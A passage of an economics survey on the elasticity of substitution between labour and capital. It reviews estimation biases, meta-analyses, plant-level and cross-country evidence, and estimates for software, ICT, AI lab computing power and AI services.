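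| True σ | Range of median estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| 1.3 | 0.85 to 1.53 |

A wrong assumption about technology can therefore make gross complements look like gross substitutes, or the reverse. Most of the wrong estimates were too close to one, because with σ near one the formula fits steady income shares however technology changes.

American data from 1952 to 2009 showed the same pattern. Léon-Ledesma and colleagues estimated σ at 0.4 to 0.7 when they let each input's efficiency grow at its own rate, but their estimate was indistinguishable from one when they required neutral progress. Statistical tests favoured the more flexible version. This is a good reason to distrust the older estimates near one, but the tests compared only constant rates of growth. The simulated technology also grew smoothly apart from random shocks, so the simulations do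 not show how well the method works when technology changes suddenly, as with the arrival of language models.

### Price changes that technology did not cause

Oberfield and Raval state the alternative to restricting technology by assumption, which is to find changes in relative prices that are unrelated to the bias of technical change. If a mild climate attracts workers to a town and lowers wages there, factories in the town face a different price ratio but can buy the same machines as factories elsewhere. The difference in their capital-labour ratios then reflects substitution. A variable like the climate, which affects the wage but is otherwise unrelated to the factory's choice of technique, is called an instrument.

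Without an instrument, estimates can go wrong even for a single firm. Firms with more productive workers tend to pay more. When σ is below one, they also use fewer workers relative to other inputs at a given wage, because each worker gets more done. An economist who cannot observe this productivity will attribute the whole gap in staffing to the higher wage, and the estimate of σ will be too high. When σ is above one, the same reasoning implies an estimate that is too low. In *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change*, Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2018) describe the upward error in estimates of substitution between labour and materials. They dealt with it by using the changing mix of inputs in Spanish manufacturing firms to infer how productive each firm's workers were.

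Instruments are hard to find for a whole country. Antràs used the size of the population, government wages and the stock of government capital, reasoning that these change the supply of labour and capital to private firms without responding to private technology. His estimates with a time trend ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, a narrower spread than before. But population is a doubtful instrument if a shortage of workers encourages automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found in countries with ageing workforces. The estimate would then include automation caused by more expensive labour.

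Local differences in wages are more convincing evidence. *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018) uses them to estimate σ at between 0.3 and 0.5 for American manufacturing plants. This estimate applies to individual plants, whereas a national σ also includes shifts of activity between plants.

### Errors in the measurements

A good instrument does not solve every problem, because the measured prices and quantities contain errors. If only w/r has random errors, they pull the estimate of σ toward zero by scattering the points sideways and flattening the fitted line. For example, misjudging how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work changes the measured wage but not the capital-labour ratio. Economists can check for this by reversing the regression, so that ln(K/L) explains ln(w/r) and the slope is 1/σ. Noise flattens that line too, which makes the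 implied σ too high. With a time trend, Antràs got 0.60 from the ordinary regression and 0.79 from the reverse one, so if random noise were the only problem, the true value would be between them.

When the rental price is calculated by dividing capital income by the capital stock, errors in the stock pull the estimate of σ toward one, because they change the capital-labour ratio and w/r by the same percentage. If statisticians overstate the stock by 10%, the measured capital-labour ratio is 10% too high and the rental price is about 9% too low, so w/r is also 10% too high. Idle machines in a recession have the same effect, because they still count as capital. So do errors in the amount of labour, because the average wage is total pay divided by that amount.

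Slow adjustment makes estimates of σ too low. A firm that faces higher wages may need years to order machines, redesign its buildings and reduce its workforce. Suppose the true σ is 0.8 and firms close a fifth of the gap between their actual and desired capital-labour ratios each year. A 1% rise in relative wages then raises the ratio by 0.16% after one year and by 0.54% after five. A researcher who relies on yearly fluctuations could report 0.16 for an economy where labour is fairly easy to replace. Grossman and Oberfield point out that the time trend makes this worse, because it can absorb the lasting changes in wages and leave only the temporary ones.

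Using the long-run movements instead brings a different risk, because two series that both drift upward can appear closely linked even if they are unrelated. Antràs tested whether relative wages and the capital-labour ratio moved together over the long run, and the answer depended on the details of the test. When he added the previous year's values to guard against a false relation, his estimate from regressing the capital-labour ratio on relative wages fell from 0.60 to 0.31.

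The last difficulty is profit. A firm with market power charges a mark-up, the excess of its price over its cost. In principle, the mark-up does not affect the basic regression, because a monopolist minimising its costs still compares wages with the rental price of capital, r. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) makes this point but adds that many studies calculate r as if mark-ups did not exist. This counts pure profit as a payment for the use of machines and makes r too high.

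A constant mark-up biases the estimate of σ only slightly. With labour at two thirds of costs and a steady 10% mark-up, a true σ of 0.5 is estimated at about 0.54. A rising mark-up causes far more bias. Suppose σ is 0.5 and relative wages rise by 30%, which raises the capital-labour ratio by 14%, while the mark-up goes from zero to 5%. The extra profit inflates the measured rental price of capital by 16%, so relative wages appear to rise by only 12% and the regression gives a σ of about 1.2. Employers' growing power over employees has a similar effect, because wages fall further below the value of what workers produce and measured relative wages rise too slowly.

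Klump and colleagues included a mark-up in their system, and Léon-Ledesma and colleagues fixed one at 10%. Both treated the mark-up as constant over the whole period, which corrects the small error from leaving it out but not the large error from ignoring how it changes.

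## What estimates for capital as a whole have found, and why they differ

Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ between labour and capital as a whole. Most are below one, but they range from near zero to well above one. They differ partly because researchers use different data and equations, and partly because some results are more likely to be published than others.

### The first estimates

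Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow, whose 1961 article made the CES function popular, also showed how to estimate σ without measuring capital. A competitive firm hires workers until an extra hour of work produces just enough to pay for itself. Under the CES function this implies:

ln(Y/L) = constant + σ × ln(w) + (1 − σ) × ln(A_L)

Here w is the wage measured in units of output. For 24 manufacturing industries, they compared wages and output per worker across as many as 19 countries, leaving out the last term, the efficiency of labour. The slopes fell between about 0.7 and 1.0, and nearly all were below one. From American data for 1909 to 1949, they estimated an elasticity of 0.57.

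Leaving out the efficiency of labour is harmless only if workers in an industry are equally efficient everywhere. Suppose σ is 0.5 and workers are 0.8% more efficient where wages are 1% higher. The slope is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. Comparisons between rich and poor countries can thus give values close to one even when capital and labour are strong complements.

A matching equation for capital relates output per unit of capital to the rental price r and the efficiency of capital, A_K. The labour and capital equations should give the same σ, but in practice the labour equation usually gives a higher one.

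### Averaging the published results

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9 if every study counts equally. Three quarters of the estimates are between zero and one, 21% are above one and 4% are negative. They cluster around two values, one near zero and the other slightly below one.

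They argue that the average is too high because of publication bias, the tendency of some results to get published more often than others. A negative σ makes no sense, so a researcher who gets one will usually look for a mistake and try another specification. A researcher whose estimate is too high by the same amount has no such sign that something is wrong. Each decision to try another specification is reasonable, but together these decisions push up the average.

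The bias is larger for imprecise studies. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and researchers publish only estimates significantly above zero. A study's standard error measures how far chance typically moves its estimate from the truth. If every study had a standard error of 0.1, nearly all the estimates would be published and their average would be about 0.5. With a standard error of 0.25, the published average would be about 0.7. With a standard error of 0.5, it would be about 1.2, because only estimates far above the true value would be published.

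For the correction, Gechert and colleagues fitted a line to this pattern, relating each estimate to its standard error. The line's value at a standard error of zero, which is what a perfectly precise study should find, is 0.49. The line rises by 0.88 for each unit of standard error, so a study with a standard error of 0.5 reports 0.93 on average. Four methods that do not assume a straight line gave corrected averages between 0.43 and 0.55.

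Some estimation methods might produce both large estimates and large standard errors, which would look like publication bias. To guard against this, Gechert and colleagues predicted standard errors from each study's number of observations, and the corrected average fell further, to 0.28. They also found more direct evidence of selection. In a narrow band around the usual threshold for statistical significance, 30 estimates were above the threshold and only 9 below.

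Two choices of method lower the figure from 0.5 to 0.3. Estimates that compare industries are about 0.2 lower than those that compare countries, and estimates from the capital equation are almost 0.3 lower than those from the labour equation. Gechert and colleagues prefer industries and the capital equation. With 50 features of the studies to take into account, they could not try every combination in a regression, so they sampled a great many regressions and averaged them, giving more weight to those that fitted better. They then calculated what an ideal study would find:

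| Version of the ideal study | σ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Their preferred choices | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.60 |
| Comparing countries instead of industries | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Quarterly data | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| Short-run response only | −0.11 | −0.38 to 0.15 |
| Net of depreciation | −0.02 | −0.30 to 0.25 |

The last two rows are a reason to treat 0.30 as a low estimate. An isoquant cannot have a negative elasticity, and Rognlie's formula would turn a gross σ of 0.30 into a net one of about 0.2 rather than −0.02. The method adds up separately estimated effects, so it can overshoot when several of them push the estimate in the same direction.

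The preference for the capital equation is also debatable. The main argument for it is that systems of equations, which use all the information together, give similar results. But the capital equation relies on the rental price of capital, which economists measure less reliably than wages, and random errors in a price pull the estimate of σ toward zero. The case for correcting publication bias is stronger than the case for preferring this equation, so 0.5 seems a safer summary of this literature than 0.3.

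Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates, all for the United States, from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They also used regression to relate the estimates to features of the studies. They put the long-run σ for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and they too rejected a value of one.

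The two results are closer than they appear from the figures 0.3 and 0.87. Before accounting for the two method choices, Gechert and colleagues' estimate is 0.5, which is inside the American range. They also say that nobody had corrected this literature for publication bias before them. Their sample spans more than 100 countries, and American estimates may be higher, as some of the recent work below suggests.

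The two studies disagree more sharply about technical change. Knoblach and colleagues found that assumptions about it were the main reason American estimates differ, while Gechert and colleagues found that these assumptions had little systematic effect. One plausible explanation is that assuming neutral technical change forces estimates of σ toward one only where income shares have been steady while capital per worker grew, as in the United States for much of the twentieth century. In a sample from many countries with less regular histories, the same assumption could push estimates in either direction.

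Neither average can remove an error that all the studies share. Gechert and colleagues point out that a meta-analysis can correct only problems that at least one earlier study has addressed. Because of the impossibility theorem, every estimate from national data depends on some assumption about technology, and averaging the estimates does not test those assumptions.

### From plants to the economy

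Estimates also differ because some describe individual firms and others describe whole economies. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy could have a σ of one even if none of its firms could replace workers with machines.

Suppose each plant needs fixed amounts of labour, a, and capital, b, to make one unit of output, which sells for 1. A plant stays open if its cost per unit, w × a + r × b, is no more than 1, where w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital. When wages rise, the plants that use the most labour close, so the economy's capital-labour ratio rises even though no surviving plant has changed its methods.

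The size of the effect depends on how plants differ. Suppose the number of plants with needs a and b is proportional to a^m × b^n, where m and n are constants. Write each plant's labour cost as u = w × a and its capital cost as v = r × b. Plants stay open if u + v is at most 1, whatever the wage, so wages and rental prices affect the totals only through the change of units:

total labour = constant × w^−(m+2) × r^−(n+1)

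total capital = constant × w^−(m+1) × r^−(n+2)

Dividing the second by the first gives K/L = constant × (w/r), so a 10% rise in relative wages raises the capital-labour ratio by 10%, which means σ is one. Houthakker's result depends on this particular spread of plants, and a different spread would give a different elasticity. So a researcher who knows how easily individual plants replace workers also needs to know how the plants differ to work out the overall elasticity.

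Oberfield and Raval measured the differences instead of assuming them. Their formula has the same form as the one for tasks:

aggregate elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × demand elasticity

The demand elasticity measures how readily customers switch between plants' products when prices change. The weight χ now measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. When wages rise, plants replace some of their workers, and customers also move toward plants that need few workers, because their prices rise least.

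Oberfield and Raval based the plant elasticity on Raval's comparison of American factories in places with different wages. Those wage differences last for decades, so the comparison shows how plants respond in the long run. Oberfield and Raval used climate and the national growth of industries outside manufacturing as instruments for local wages. If hospitals expand across the country, for example, factories in a town with many hospitals will have to pay their workers more. The elasticities estimated with these instruments ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, similar to the simpler estimates.

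Comparing plants owned by the same firm gave higher figures, between 0.55 and 0.65. Oberfield and Raval suspect that firms pay similar wages at all their plants, so actual wages differ less between those plants than between the towns they are in. That would pull the estimate toward one.

In 1987, the average plant elasticity was 0.43 and χ averaged about 0.1. The demand elasticities were mostly between 3 and 7, but materials make up about half of a plant's costs, which weakens the effect of wages on its price. Allowing for that, the figure to use in the calculation was 2.9. The average elasticity within an industry was therefore 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68. Shifts between industries raised it to 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole.

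Houthakker's result does not apply to American factories because their capital intensity varies too little. With these figures, the average industry would have an elasticity of one only if χ were about 0.23. Even a χ of 0.2 would require the gap between the most and least capital-intensive plants to be more than three times as wide as it was.

In the years studied, the elasticity for manufacturing was between 0.5 and 0.7. With the plant and demand elasticities held at their 1997 values and only the mix of plants changing, it fell from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. Allowing for plants that open and close when wages change gave a range of 0.35 to 0.65. Because plants in all towns can buy the same machines, the method cannot detect technology that companies develop in response to national wages. In the study's model, including this response would bring the elasticity closer to one but never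 above it.

These results matter for explaining why labour's share of income in American manufacturing fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011. Wages rose relative to the rental price of capital over that period, and with σ below one, this raised labour's share by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Something else must have lowered it. Oberfield and Raval attribute 20 percentage points of decline between 1970 and 2010 to biased technical change, about half of it after 2000. If σ were 2, technical change would account for only 7 points.

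Here "biased technical change" means everything that prices do not explain, so the 20 points include the effects of moving work abroad and higher mark-ups as well as automation. Prices contributed about as much before 2000 as after, so cheaper or more plentiful capital cannot by itself explain the sudden acceleration.

### Trends across countries

The best-known estimate above one comes from comparing countries. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) found that labour's share of income had fallen in most countries and industries since the early 1980s. In the corporate sector, it fell worldwide from about 64% in 1975 to 59%. They attributed about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. The price of investment goods relative to consumer goods fell by about 2% a decade before 1980 and by about 10% a decade afterwards.

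Their method uses the capital equation, rewritten in terms of income shares. If technology and mark-ups stay the same:

percentage change in capital's share = (1 − σ) × percentage change in the rental price of capital

Investment goods became cheaper faster in some countries than in others. If σ is above one, capital's share of income should have risen most where their price fell most. "The Global Decline of the Labor Share" (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) compared trends over at least 15 years in each country and found this pattern, which implied a σ of about 1.25.

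A fall of about a quarter in the price of investment goods, roughly the decline over three decades, then raises capital's share from 36% to nearly 39%. That increase is about half the size of the five-point fall in labour's share. With σ at 0.7, the same fall in price would reduce capital's share to 33%.

*Trends in Factor Shares*, a summary of this research, contrasts the result with estimates from changes over time, which are generally below one. Comparing long trends avoids the bias from slow adjustment and the need for a time trend to represent technology in each country.

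But the method works only if technology is unrelated to the price of investment goods, and the two are probably related. Cheaper computers arrived with software that could do new tasks, and countries that bought more equipment may have automated more. If σ were 0.7, automation would have had to raise capital's share by about six points, from 33% to 39%, to produce the same figures. If automation was also greatest where prices fell fastest, comparing countries would give a σ above one even though the true value was below one.

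The method also uses the price of investment goods to measure the rental price of capital, which is correct only if interest rates and wear stay constant. If the interest rate falls from 5% to 3%, the yearly cost of the $100,000 machine in the first section falls from $18,000 to $16,000, or by 11%, even though its price is unchanged. Gechert and colleagues cite later work that traced the high estimate to biases and concluded that capital accumulation cannot explain the fall in labour's share. They also cite older warnings that comparisons between countries exaggerate σ, because countries with high efficiency tend to have high wages.

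The gap between 1.25 and Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7 may exist partly because the two methods measure different things. Oberfield and Raval's comparison of factories holds national technology fixed. The 1.25 estimate uses trends over several decades, which include whatever firms chose to automate as machines became cheaper, and in the task model this can raise the elasticity greatly. If so, 1.25 is a better guide to how much labour cheap capital eventually replaces. It is probably too high even for that purpose, because it also includes automation that would have happened whatever machines cost.

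### Long-run movements and recent estimates

Estimates of σ based on long-run changes can still be well below one. In 2017 Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick used data on American industries to separate slow movements in prices and quantities from yearly fluctuations, and estimated σ from the slow movements. They found that including the fluctuations makes estimates too low, as one would expect when firms adjust slowly, but their preferred estimate was still only 0.40. Neiman and Karabarbounis also used long-run trends and estimated 1.25, so the difference must come mainly from comparing countries instead of industries in one country, or from how each method treats technology.

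Comparing trends between countries is different from estimating σ separately for each one. Del Río and Rebelo, in *OECD labour share trends* (2025), did the latter for 29 rich and middle-income countries, with quarterly data up to the end of 2019. They used a normalised system of three equations, like the one Klump and colleagues had applied to the United States, and two statistical methods. All the estimates were below one, with averages of 0.48 and 0.54:

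| Country | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Germany | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Japan | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Britain | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| United States | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Greece | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The second method allows for unobserved changes in productivity that may affect how much capital and labour firms use. For Sweden, the choice of method changes the estimate by 0.28, although each estimate has a standard error of less than 0.002. The standard errors are therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty about σ.

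Del Río and Rebelo calculated the rental price of capital by dividing the income left after wages by the capital stock. This method's errors mostly make a low σ look higher, so they are unlikely to explain the low estimates. A more serious limitation is that the data for most of the countries cover only about 25 years, which is a short period for distinguishing a steady bias in technology from a long-run response to prices.

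They found that capital accumulation raised labour's share in nearly all the countries and that biased technical change lowered it by slightly more. In most countries the efficiency of capital appeared to fall, as it had in Antràs's American data. They considered explanations such as badly chosen investment and idle equipment, but automation can produce the same pattern.

Autor and Kausik's 2026 estimates, 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other countries, are higher, but σ is still below one and higher in the United States than elsewhere. Estimates for Canada show how much the result can depend on the period and the specification. Del Río and Rebelo put σ at 0.36 to 0.38 for 1997 to 2019. An earlier study they list, which used the same kind of production function and data from 1961 to 2012, put it between 0.92 and 2.22.

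### The size of the disagreement

The main estimates range from 0.3 to 1.25, a gap much larger than any rise over time that economists have found. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates from more recent data are higher by about 0.004 a year, all else being equal. At that rate σ would rise by 0.2 in fifty years and would take more than two centuries to go from the lowest estimate to the highest. A higher σ in a newer study than in an older one is therefore weak evidence that σ has risen, unless both studies used the same method on the same kind of data.

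The effect of a rise in σ also depends on which estimate is right. If σ is now 0.92, as Autor and Kausik estimate for the United States, an increase of 0.2 would take it past one. If it is now 0.3, the same increase would leave capital and labour strong complements, and the supply of workers would still limit how much an economy could produce.

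## Whether software, computing and AI replace labour more readily than other capital

Most capital consists of buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery, so an estimate of σ for all capital mainly describes how easily those replace labour. Software and computers could be replacing workers much faster without changing that estimate much. Several economists have therefore estimated σ separately for each kind of capital. Their estimates for software and information technology range from about 0.4 to 1.7, and nearly all their data come from before AI could do much office work.

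### How one figure hides the others

Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, studied nine euro-area countries. In 2020, 82% of capital's income there went to what Jerbashian calls traditional capital (buildings, vehicles and most machinery), 15% to intellectual property (which includes software and research), and 2% to information and communication technology, or ICT (computers and communications equipment). Software matters more for growth than these small shares suggest. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, attribute about half of recent growth in American labour productivity to software.

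Suppose a firm spends 65 on wages, 30 on equipment and buildings, and 5 on software. Its σ is 1.6 between labour and software, and 0.6 between labour and other capital. The price of software then falls by half relative to wages, and the price of other capital falls by a fifth. The firm now uses about three times as much software per hour of labour as before. For every 65 it spends on wages, it spends about 7.6 on software and 27.4 on other capital, which still add up to 35. An economist who looked only at total capital would see it getting cheaper while income shares stayed the same, and would conclude that σ is one.

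### Estimates above one

The clearest evidence that software differs from other capital comes from South Korean firms. Aum and Shin (2024) split each firm's capital into equipment and software, and used differences in wages between regions and industries as an instrument. They estimate σ at 0.6 between labour and equipment, in line with other studies of firms, but at 1.6 between labour and software.

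The software estimate hardly changed as the paper developed, at 1.6 in a seminar version and 1.7 in a draft from May 2022. The equipment estimate rose more, from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.6, but stayed well below one. A common problem with comparisons between places is that they may differ in other ways, and the software estimate is too high if high-wage regions also attract the kinds of business that need a lot of software.

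Aum and Shin attribute two thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018 to software. By their estimate, half of that effect, or about a third of the fall, came from firms using software instead of workers. The other half came from mark-ups, which rose as software improved and were already higher at the firms that used the most software. Cheaper equipment made little difference to labour's share, because substitution and mark-ups pushed it in opposite directions.

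Jerbashian reached a similar contrast with national data for 1996 to 2020. A plain CES formula gives every pair of inputs the same σ, so Jerbashian nested one formula inside another. ICT and intellectual property combine into digital capital, digital capital combines with labour, and that bundle combines with traditional capital. Each stage has its own σ. Jerbashian also tried other ways of arranging the inputs, and the same arrangement on American data:

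| Arrangement | σ of labour with digital capital | σ of labour with traditional capital |
|---|---|---|
| Labour combines with digital capital first | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Labour combines with traditional capital first | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| All capital combines first, then labour | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| First arrangement, United States only | 1.71 | 0.72 |

Digital capital is a gross substitute for labour in every row, but the size of the gap depends on which arrangement the economist chooses. Jerbashian prefers the first arrangement because it matches research on automation, although the second fits the European data better. The American estimates rest on 24 yearly observations and change with the starting values Jerbashian uses in the estimation.

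The price of ICT investment fell by 4.6% a year relative to other prices, yet ICT's share of income fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. Taken alone, this is what we would expect if ICT were a gross complement of labour. Intellectual property's share of income rose from 3.6% to 5.1%, although its price fell by only 0.3% a year. The finding that digital capital replaces labour therefore depends on including intellectual property, which may have grown for reasons unrelated to its price, such as companies having more use for research and software in this period.

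The figures in the table come from a December 2024 draft. That draft also estimates σ between labour and all capital at 1.37 in 1996, which is odd because the figure should be an average of the estimates for the two kinds of capital, but it is higher than both. If both kinds of capital grow by the same percentage, the draft's own formula gives an overall σ of about 0.8. The published version, Jerbashian (2026), keeps the contrast between digital and traditional capital, but its overall σ is below one, though rising over time.

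### Different jobs, different elasticities

Computers replace some workers and help others, so σ may depend on the job as much as on the machine. In *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023) worked out which equipment workers used in each of 327 US occupations between 1984 and 2015. They searched official job descriptions from 1977 and 2015 for more than 7,000 kinds of tool. They divided the national stock of each of 24 types of equipment and software among occupations, based on the tools each job used and the number of people in it.

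Caunedo and colleagues estimate that σ averages 1.5 in middle-skill and low-skill occupations and 0.81 in high-skill ones. For all occupations together it is 0.88, which, taken alone, would suggest that equipment and labour are mild complements everywhere. In their model, the large fall in equipment prices over these years moved 2.9% of workers between occupations, compared with 3.0% in reality. When they gave every occupation the same σ, it moved only 0.5%.

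A σ above one does not necessarily mean that cheaper machines reduce employment in an occupation. Cheaper machines also make the occupation's work cheaper, so customers buy more of it. At a given wage, the two effects combine as follows:

change in employment = capital's share of costs × (demand elasticity − σ) × fall in the price of capital

Caunedo and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is 1.34. At that demand elasticity, cheaper capital reduces employment if σ is above 1.34 and raises it if σ is below. For example, if capital accounts for 30% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, employment falls by about 0.5% when σ is 1.5 and rises by about 1.6% when σ is 0.81. When σ is between 1 and 1.34, employment grows even though labour's share of income falls.

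The method probably misses the most complete cases of replacement, because it assigns a machine to whoever operates it. Digital projectors replaced most film projectionists, and other cinema staff now run them. The projectors count as equipment those staff use, so the comparison leaves out the projectionists' lost jobs.

### When there are more than two inputs

Bontadini and colleagues found no kind of capital with an elasticity above one. Their study, still a preliminary draft in April 2026, divides inputs into labour, ICT (including software), other physical capital and other intangible capital, such as research and organisation.

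One number can describe how a firm's mix of inputs changes if it uses only two. If it uses computers, floor space, research and labour, a fall in the price of computers may also change how much floor space and research it wants, which in turn affects its demand for labour. A common measure for this case is the Allen elasticity, which is the percentage change in demand for one input when the price of another rises by 1%, divided by that other input's share of costs. Unlike in the two-input case, whether this elasticity is above or below one doesn't show which of the two inputs being compared gains income relative to the other.

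The Morishima elasticity does show this. It measures how much the ratio of two inputs changes when the price of one of them changes and the firm adjusts everything else:

Morishima elasticity of i for j = % change in use of i when j's price rises by 1% − % change in use of j

Bontadini and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in the price of ICT reduces firms' use of it by 0.58% and increases their use of labour by about 0.02%, so labour per unit of ICT rises by about 0.6%. A 1% rise in wages reduces the use of labour by 0.15% and increases the use of ICT by 0.24%, so ICT per hour of labour rises by 0.39%. The two figures differ because firms adjust their other inputs differently when labour becomes more expensive than when ICT does, so replacing labour with ICT need not be as easy as the reverse.

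The rule about income shares then works as it does with two inputs. When j's price rises by 1%, the ratio of i's cost share to j's changes by (σ − 1)%, where σ is the Morishima elasticity. If σ is below one, j loses share relative to i when it becomes cheaper.

Their data cover nine industries in 12 countries: the United States, Britain and ten countries of the European Union. They averaged the yearly changes in prices and cost shares over 1998–2007 and over 2011–2019, which avoids the financial crisis and reduces the effect of slow adjustment. With only two inputs, capital and labour, their σ is 0.54. Between ICT and everything else it is 0.82, and between software and everything else it is 0.39. With four inputs, every Morishima elasticity lies between 0.38 and 0.89. Those involving labour are:

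| Kind of capital | When its own price changes | When wages change |
|---|---|---|
| ICT, including software | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Other physical capital | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Other intangible capital | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Bontadini and colleagues used these estimates to simulate income shares over 40 years. If prices follow their 2011–2019 trends, labour's share falls slightly. If ICT becomes 10% cheaper every year, labour's share rises and ICT's share falls to zero within 30 years. If ICT becomes 20% cheaper every year and other intangible capital 10% cheaper, labour's share rises further. They interpret these results as support for the bottleneck view.

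The direction of the simulated change follows from the estimates, but the results for later years are not credible. ICT begins at about 4% of costs, and a 10% fall in its price raises labour's share by only about 0.2 percentage points at first. In the equations, each further 10% fall in price takes about the same amount off ICT's share. Once that share is below about 1.6%, the estimates imply that firms buy less ICT as it gets cheaper, which no cost-minimising firm would do.

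### Why the estimates disagree

The Morishima elasticity does not explain why Jerbashian's results differ from those of Bontadini and colleagues. When two inputs sit in the same CES nest, the Morishima elasticity between them equals the σ of that nest, so Jerbashian's 1.19 is comparable with 0.59 and 0.39. The data are also similar, since both studies use versions of the same European database and share seven countries.

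Bontadini and colleagues and Jerbashian differ mainly in how they explain the growth of intangible capital. Bontadini and colleagues give each input a constant that captures steady bias in technology. In their simulation where prices follow their recent trends, the share of non-software intangibles rises mainly because of that constant. Jerbashian groups much of the same capital with ICT and attributes its growth mostly to substitution for labour. Jerbashian's model also lets each input's efficiency grow at a steady rate, but the estimates imply, implausibly, that the efficiency of ICT doubled every year and that of intellectual property fell by about 11% a year. The σ between ICT and intellectual property is so close to one that their efficiencies barely affect income shares, so the efficiency estimates can take extreme values.

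The two studies also cover different industries. Jerbashian uses data on whole economies, while Bontadini and colleagues exclude the information and communication industry because substitution may work differently there. If software companies replace their own staff with software more easily than other firms do, excluding them lowers the estimated σ.

Aum and Shin's estimate of 1.6 for software conflicts most directly with the 0.39 of Bontadini and colleagues. Aum and Shin use differences in wages in Korea. Firms in high-wage and low-wage regions can buy the same software at the same price, so an unreliable index of software prices has little effect on the estimate. Bontadini and colleagues rely on changes in measured software prices, which statisticians find hard to adjust for quality. Aum and Shin's method is better suited to software, although their estimate covers one country. The studies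 suggest that software and ICT replace labour more readily than buildings and ordinary machines do, but it remains unclear whether σ for software is above one.

### Computing power in AI research

AI laboratories are unusual because their main equipment has an hourly market price. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the σ between research staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared computing power per employee with the average wage relative to the cost of renting processors, using 27 company-year observations between 2014 and 2024.

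In the first specification, σ is 2.58, so computing power is a strong substitute for researchers. In the second, σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that each researcher needs a fixed amount of the other input.

The specifications differ only in that input. The first uses computing power itself. The second uses the number of experiments at close to the size of the company's largest models, on the assumption that small experiments become less informative as models grow. This number is research computing power divided by the computing power needed to train a leading model.

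Suppose that processing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and that a laboratory increases its computing power per researcher a hundredfold. The first specification gives a σ of 2, since 100 is 10 squared. Suppose also that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown a thousandfold. A full-size experiment is then a hundred times more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, and the laboratory runs a tenth as many per researcher, so the second specification gives a σ of 0.5. The estimates differ, although the laboratory's choices are the same, because the first specification measures the input as processing, which became cheaper relative to wages, while the second measures it as full-size experiments, which became more expensive.

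Whitfill and Wu's data exaggerate this reversal. They had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of a company's training computing power. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. When their regression also includes training power, that variable accounts for nearly all the growth in research power. Little is left for wages to explain, so σ comes out near zero. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

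The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. An elasticity of 0.89 would make computing power a complement to labour, though they describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and the wage data for many years come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay.

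Even an accurate estimate would be little help in judging whether AI can replace human researchers. Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI research could accelerate sharply without more computing power once AI could do everything researchers do, so their "labour" includes thinking by machines. If σ is below one, a shortage of experiments limits progress however many human or AI researchers there are. AI could replace every human researcher even if σ were near zero.

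### Evidence on AI services

Direct evidence on substitution between labour and AI services is still limited. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, compared firms' spending on online freelancers and AI providers using records from Ramp, which handles payments for other firms. According to Ramp Economics Lab's summary, *AI's First Substitution*, freelancers' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI providers' share rose from zero to nearly 3%. More than half of the firms that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely.

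As with the freelancing results described earlier, this could reflect either a high σ or the new abilities of language models, and telling the two apart would require an instrument for the price of AI. Spending on AI rose by more than five times as much as spending on freelancers fell, so most of the increase did not come out of freelancers' pay.

Katz and Jung, in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, estimated a two-level CES function for 67 countries, measuring adoption by visits to generative AI platforms. They found that AI had made most groups of workers more productive but had not significantly changed how easily employers substitute one group for another. Their model treats AI as making workers more efficient rather than as a separate input, so it contains no elasticity of substitution between AI and labour.

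Without an estimate of the elasticity, some economists calculate results for both substitutes and complements. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, simulated a 1% fall in the price of imported AI in a typical Latin American economy. If AI and formal employees are substitutes, demand for formal employees weakens and more people work informally, but if they are complements, formal employment expands.

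### Cloud services in the accounts

Firms usually reach AI through the cloud, paying a provider for each use. National accounts treat these payments as running costs, like electricity, and record the processors as capital of the company that owns them. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the payments are really rent for capital. For an industry that uses AI, the correct income ratio would be:

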